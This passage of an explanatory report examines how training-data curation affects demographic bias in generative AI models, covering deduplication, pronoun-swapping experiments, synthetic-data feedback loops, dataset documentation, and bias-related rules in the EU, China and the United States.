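SemDeDup widened both gender gaps but narrowed the age gaps slightly. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on gender and skin tone, with almost no loss of general accuracy, but it increased the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. In a separate test of image search, FairDeDup reduced racial skew but made age skew 23% worse than with the full data.

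The models trained on half the data also had half as many training steps, so some of their difference from the full-data model may come from shorter training. The comparison between the two deduplication methods is still fair. Since FairDeDup needs little extra computation, a team already planning to deduplicate has good reason to use something like it and then check for age bias separately.

### Swapping pronouns in text

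Researchers have retrained generative text models on data that differs only in its pronouns, which gives much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between data and outputs. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of language models along with the exact order of their training data. For four of these models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining on the same text, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% with this change.

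One of the tests, WinoBias, uses sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" to measure whether a model's handling of the pronoun depends on occupational stereotypes. The swap reduced every model's preference for stereotypes, and the largest model ended up with a preference against them. General language performance fell only slightly.

Changing 7% of the training was enough to reverse a bias, even though stereotypes can form very early in pretraining. But the method was crude, because it made the last part of the data almost entirely feminine rather than balanced. In practice, a developer would probably keep the original text and add a copy with the pronouns swapped, so that "he" and "she" appear equally often with each occupation. Some of the copies would still be false, such as a biography that calls Napoleon "she".

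In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first found the WinoBias sentences that a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and incorrectly when it didn't. Then they retrained the model on a short stretch of early pretraining data, after changing stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in documents that mentioned the occupations from those sentences. The software had to parse each sentence, because "his book" becomes "her book" but "the book was his" becomes "the book was hers".

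The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank for both models, both for occupations associated with men and for those associated with women. The smaller model was more biased at the start and improved more. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times because identical training runs gave slightly different results.

The study tested only sentences on which the models had already shown bias, so the average improvement over all sentences would be smaller. It also stopped soon after the change. If the rest of pretraining had used the original text, the stereotypes might well have returned.

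The same study suggests why editing the obvious documents isn't enough. In an experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in a batch of data that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models' accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than that of a baseline that always chose the most common answer. They had learned the facts partly from other documents or from earlier batches. A model can probably learn to associate engineers with men in the same indirect way, from texts that mention engineers without a pronoun and from texts about men that never mention engineers.

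### More women, the same descriptions

A correction can fix how often each group appears without changing how the group is described. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old, for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations, without stating a gender. A simple program assigned each text a gender, mostly by counting pronouns.

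Women outnumbered men on average across the models and occupations. Mickel and colleagues think developers probably intervened to increase the number of women, because earlier models mostly linked male-dominated jobs with men.

The team then looked for words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender, and compared them with the words the models used when the request specified a woman or a man. If the words match closely, the model describes women in much the same way whether or not the request specifies gender. The differences between women and men persisted, and many reflected stereotypes. On average, they were stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

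Adding women can increase the number of stereotypes readers see. Suppose half of a model's biographies of women doctors dwell on how caring they are. If 100 of its 1,000 biographies of doctors are about women, readers see 50 such descriptions. If 600 are about women and the share that dwell on caring stays at half, readers see 300.

The developers of these models may have used post-training to make women appear more often, so the study doesn't measure the effect of rebalancing pretraining data. But the same arithmetic applies to a dataset, because giving pictures of women a weight of 2 also doubles the influence of every stereotyped picture among them.

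### Changing the model or the prompt instead

A developer can also leave the training data alone and correct the finished product. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites users' requests before passing them to the image generator. After early tests, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a more diverse range of people when a request was vague.

Rewriting requests is far cheaper than retraining the model, and a developer can change the rewriting rules in a day. The rules can also treat a request for a doctor differently from one for a medieval king. But rewriting can go wrong, as it did with historical pictures in Google's Gemini in 2024. Early versions of OpenAI's system sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to non-human things. DALL·E 3 could also apply a description to the wrong person. When a request described a guitarist as Asian, the model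 tended to draw the violinist beside him as Asian too.

OpenAI limited how much it rewrote requests to keep the system fast. In its test of how well the system varied its descriptions of people, tuned instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Sending the request through a second language model raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched the simpler, faster version. Rewriting also works only where the developer controls the software, so anyone who downloads an open model such as Stable Diffusion and runs it without a rewriting step gets the uncorrected outputs.

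Post-training changes the model itself, so the correction applies wherever the model is used. However, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that post-training can make models portray all members of a group as alike. This is especially harmful to groups that people have long portrayed in one-dimensional ways. Even if half the engineers a model describes are women, it might portray every one of them as a determined pioneer in a man's world, and a count of women would miss this.

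Late corrections seem to change how often a group appears more easily than what it is associated with, both in *CLIP the Bias* and in the language models that Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak studied. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably use post-training or prompts to adjust how often each group appears, and focus most of its data work on associations. The evidence comes from small models and from models that don't generate pictures, so it may not hold for the leading systems.

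### When outputs become training data

A team can use synthetic images to add people who are underrepresented in its data. Image generators nearly always follow a stated gender, so a request for "a woman doctor" will produce one. Everything the request leaves out, such as her age, her expression and whether she is holding a child, still comes from associations the generator learned from its own training data. Adding these pictures gives the team the right number of women but also brings those associations into its dataset. The team should therefore run the same association check on synthetic pictures as on any other source before adding them.

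The team also has to leave gender out of enough of the new captions to change what the model draws by default. If all the new pictures have the caption "a woman doctor", the next model learns what to draw when a user asks for a woman doctor, but it may still draw men when the user asks for "a doctor".

Bias can also enter the next dataset when nobody is trying to correct anything. Developers may generate examples just to get more data, and web crawls collect AI-generated pictures and stories that people have posted online. A team that asked Stable Diffusion for engineers without stating a gender would get only about 10% women, and adding those pictures to the original training data would lower the overall share of women. Similarly, if people publish AI-written children's stories in which hardly any animal is female, the next language model will have even fewer examples of female animals to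 learn from.

An invented calculation shows how the effect can build up over several generations. Suppose women are 25% of the doctors in pictures that people took, and each model draws women four-fifths as often as they appear in its training data. If a fraction g of each new dataset comes from the previous model, the share of women in the next model's outputs is

next share = 0.8 × [(1 − g) × 25% + g × share in the previous model's outputs]

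| Model | Each later dataset entirely generated (g = 1) | Each later dataset half generated (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Second | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| Third | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| Fifth | 8.2% | 16.8% |

With only generated data, the share keeps falling towards zero. With half the data from people, it levels off at 16.7%, because the new photographs keep raising it. If the models copied their data exactly, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.8 and the share would stay at 25%. The damage from this feedback therefore depends on how strongly the model amplifies bias and how much of the data is new. Real factors would differ between occupations and groups, and post-training could raise or lower them.

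A team can limit the problem if it knows which examples are synthetic. OpenAI attaches metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5, mainly so that people can tell where they came from. Developers could use such marks to find generated pictures in a web crawl, then count them separately or leave them out. This would find only some of them, since metadata is easy to remove and not every generator adds a watermark.

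## Written records and legal duties to check

No one can tell from a finished model alone whether its developer checked the training data for bias. If half the doctors an image generator draws are women, the developer may have balanced the training data, corrected the model in post-training or rewritten users' requests. Anyone who can't inspect the data has to rely on what the developer has written down, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

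### Datasheets and data cards

The best-known written record is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet is a list of several dozen questions for a dataset's creators, about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. Some of the questions concern groups and gaps. For the invented set of 1,000 doctors, the creators could answer them well or badly:

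| Question, in short | Informative answer | Nearly empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sample representative of a larger set, and how did you verify this? | No. Women are 25% of the pictures and 40% of doctors in the country of sale. | The data comes from diverse sources. |
| Does the dataset identify groups such as genders, and how are they distributed? | Yes, by perceived gender: 250 women and 750 men, corrected for the classifier's known errors. | The dataset has no gender field. |
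| Could its composition lead to stereotyping? | Yes. Captions mention a child for 20% of the women and 8% of the men. | Users should be aware of possible bias. |

Data cards, which Mahima Pushkarna and two colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, cover similar matters at three levels of detail. A reader can first learn whether the dataset records attributes such as gender or ethnicity, then see the numbers, and then read why the team chose those categories. A buyer may need only the first level, but an auditor will need the last.

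Both formats depend on the creators' honesty and effort, since nobody else has to verify the answers. They also describe one dataset at a time. A developer who combines hundreds of datasets, filters them and changes their proportions could have a good datasheet for each and still not know who is represented in the final mix, which would need its own record.

A common format would at least make such records easier to compare. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) provide templates for datasets and models in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Developers could fill them in even for datasets they keep private. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes staff time, can delay a release and may expose confidential information, but point out that it brings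 together facts that would otherwise stay scattered among teams. NIST plans to submit the final version to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. The document would become an international project only if that committee proposed it and the relevant ISO/IEC subcommittee accepted it. Use of any resulting standard would be voluntary.

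### What leading developers disclose

The leading companies publish a model card or system card with each major release, mostly about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) each describe the training data in a short passage that lists broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, material from other companies, and data from users or contractors, and mentions filtering. Both cards report scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, but BBQ tests the finished model. Neither card gives any group's share of the training data or describes whose material the filters removed.

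OpenAI's 2026 cards for its image generators are no more informative on this point. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and also found developers who described their policy on harmful data only in general terms. The companies may run thorough checks in private, but readers can't tell whether they run any.

Developers have some reason to keep their sources secret, because competitors could copy them and copyright holders could sue. These risks are a weak reason to withhold counts of how often the data mentions different groups, since Meta published counts of pronouns and identity terms for Llama 2 without releasing the data.

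### The EU's duty to examine data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Developers must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. They must also state what the data is supposed to represent and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with this year's changes marked.

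Article 10 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom customers will use it. The data must also take account of the place and setting of use. These requirements imply a target distribution based on the people affected by the system, rather than equal shares for each group or the makeup of the web. Article 10 contains no formula or threshold, so a developer still has to decide how large a gap from that target is acceptable and defend the choice to a regulator.

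High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, along with safety components of some regulated products. A general chatbot or image generator is not normally high-risk. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's language model must comply, but it may know little about the pretraining data beyond what is in the model card. The company can examine the data it adds and test the tool on different groups, but it is less clear how much it must find out about the pretraining data.

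The duty is also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers the amount of each type of data, the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and any licensed, user or synthetic data. The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. It is much less useful for a bias check, because a developer can complete it without counting how often any group appears.

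The Act does mention bias in its rules for the technical records that these developers must keep for regulators. Under Annex XI, the records must describe methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the data, "where applicable". The annex requires only a description, so developers don't have to reach any particular balance. The public has no right to see these records, and developers of most open-source models don't have to keep them.

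### Using sensitive data to find bias

A team can't measure how a dataset represents an ethnic or religious group without some record of who belongs to it. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally prohibits the use of such sensitive data. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025), Marvin van Bekkum illustrates the conflict with an agency that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from their parents. Its system uses each student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. Together, these may act as a substitute for ethnicity, and the agency can only find out by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode would probably not help, because they describe all residents rather than students with grants.

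EU law prohibits discrimination on six grounds. Van Bekkum notes that the GDPR treats four of them as sensitive (disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation) but not gender or age. A developer can therefore count women and men under the ordinary privacy rules but needs a special justification to count Muslims or disabled people. Explicit consent is one such justification. Sony obtained it from the people in FHIBE, but a developer could not realistically ask everyone whose data is in a web crawl.

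The AI Act originally included an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. Developers of generative models can now rely on it. There are six conditions, and a team labelling the perceived ethnicity of people in photographs would probably have to apply them like this:

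| Condition in Article 4a | What the team would do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough | First try methods such as searching captions for nationalities |
| Limits on reuse, and strong security such as replacing names with codes | Store the labels separately and keep them out of other projects |
| Strict, documented control of access | Let only authorised staff see the labels |
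| No transfer to other parties or access by them | Give an outside auditor group totals instead of individual labels |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Make new labels for a later check if the old ones are gone |
| A written explanation of why the data was strictly necessary | Record which alternatives failed |

The ban on outside access and the duty to delete protect the people in the pictures, but they make a bias check harder to verify. Girrbach's team gave other researchers access to its labels for LAION-400M on request. A company relying on Article 4a could not share its labels that way, so outsiders would have to trust its totals.

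For developers of ordinary generative models, the exception applies only when the processing is strictly necessary to find or correct the kinds of serious bias covered by Article 10. It isn't clear that a shortage of Asian doctors in generated pictures would qualify. A developer could argue that repeated stereotypes harm people's fundamental rights, but the link is less direct than when a hiring tool rejects Asian applicants. Article 4a also does not itself require these developers to check for bias.

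Article 5 could also affect image audits, because it bans systems that use biometric data such as facial images to sort individuals by race, religion or sexual orientation. Osborne Clarke's text includes an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired" biometric datasets. The exception would probably cover an audit of licensed photographs, but it would cover pictures from a web crawl only if the developer had collected them legally.

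The Commission's first proposal would have allowed the use of sensitive data where it was merely "necessary". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to restore the standard of strict necessity and to limit the wider permission to cases where bias could have serious enough effects. The final text requires strict necessity and lists the harms that count, which addresses much of their concern.

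The authorities' caution is reasonable, because a database of millions of people's apparent religion or ethnicity would be dangerous if it leaked. But many checks don't need one. A random sample of 10,000 people gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points for a group with a true share of 1%, which is precise enough to reveal most important gaps, although labelling mistakes could add a larger error. Reweighting individual pictures requires many more labels, so it is harder to justify under Article 4a than measurement is.

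### China's limit on "unhealthy" content

China has a much more specific procedure, but it is designed to find different faults. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must not collect from that source. Before training, the developer must also sample the collected data and apply the same limit.

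An appendix lists 29 risks that make content illegal or unhealthy. Nine concern discrimination. Eight of these cover one ground each (ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation and health), and the ninth covers other discrimination. The eight risks listed before them concern violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting pornography. The other 12 concern commercial violations and individual rights, such as copyright and privacy.

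The procedure therefore enforces political censorship along with the rules against discrimination. If 6% of a news site's articles contained banned criticism of the government, a developer would have to reject the whole site, including its reports on women's sport or disability. Someone who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether the site had published racist content or banned political criticism.

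The required keyword lists give more weight to politics than to discrimination. A developer needs at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the "core values" group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Like C4's blocklist, these lists can remove harmless text. The standard also allows classifiers and human checks, which may catch some of the mistakes.

A second appendix describes how an assessor would test the filtered data:

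| Check | Amount sampled for each type of data | Share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| By people | At least 4,000 items | 96% |
| By keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of all items | 98% |

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure the overall pass rate well. If 96% of the data is acceptable, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. But a dataset of a billion pictures could pass the human check with 40 million unacceptable ones. The sample could also miss rare problems, since content that makes up 0.01% of the data would appear in it less than once on average.

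The appendix sets no minimum sample size for assessing each source before collection, and small samples give unreliable results near the 5% limit. If 4% of a site's pages are unacceptable, a developer who samples 100 pages has about a one in five chance of finding six or more unacceptable ones and wrongly rejecting the site.

None of these tests measures how often a group appears. A dataset with no pictures of women could pass, because the tests check for discriminatory content in the material that is present. The standard requires several sources for each language and type of data, and a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign material, but it gives no proportions. More sources might improve representation, although they could all underrepresent the same group.

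The standard also requires separate consent from each person whose sensitive information appears in the training data, unless another legal ground applies. It has no equivalent of Article 4a for bias checks.

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it probably matters more in practice than that suggests because it supports the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

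### Guidance and disclosure in the United States

The most detailed official list of checks comes from the United States and is voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile for generative AI, includes harmful bias among 12 risks. It suggests that developers measure how well training data covers demographic groups and subgroups, how balanced the data's sources are, and whether features such as dialect or image metadata reveal group membership. It also suggests considering how unequal internet access affects the data, what hate-speech filters remove, and how much of the data is AI-generated. Its suggested methods for reducing bias include resampling.

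The profile also recommends estimating measurement errors, which in an image audit would include a classifier's mistakes. It sets no target shares or limits. NIST acknowledges that it can be hard to choose the right baseline when the possible harm is a difference between groups.

The profile's future is uncertain. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST is also revising the parent document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on that document's web page. According to the notice, the White House told NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice doesn't mention the generative AI profile. NIST could keep the advice on measuring group coverage under another name, but the administration's campaign against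 "woke AI" makes a stronger version unlikely.

California has a binding law, AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, if they released or substantially changed it in 2022 or later. The summary has to cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and the approximate number and types of data points
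- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether the developer used synthetic data

The law has exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence. It doesn't require any information about demographic groups. A developer who filtered or reweighted the data should disclose this in the part of the summary about cleaning and modification, but could mention a safety filter without saying whose data it removed.

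### How the rules compare

| Rule | What a developer must measure | What it must fix | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Likely harmful biases, gaps and representativeness | Biases it finds, by "appropriate measures" | No group counts; regulators and customers receive some information about the data |
| EU, general-purpose models | No group shares; must record any methods for detecting bias | No required balance | Summary of training content |
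| China's recommended standard | Share of illegal or "unhealthy" content | Reject sources above 5% and filter the rest | No group counts |
| NIST profile (voluntary) | Suggests group coverage, balance and other sources of bias | Suggests methods such as resampling | Suggests documentation, with no duty to publish |
| California's AB 2013 | Approximate number of data points | Nothing | Summary of datasets and how the developer modified them |

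Suppose the 1,000 pictures of doctors are for a general image generator. In the EU and California, the developer would have to publish a summary of where its data came from, but wouldn't have to say that only 250 of the doctors are women. In China, the pictures would pass if each was acceptable on its own. Of these rules, only NIST's voluntary profile would prompt the developer to count the women, and the developer would still have to decide whether 250 was enough.
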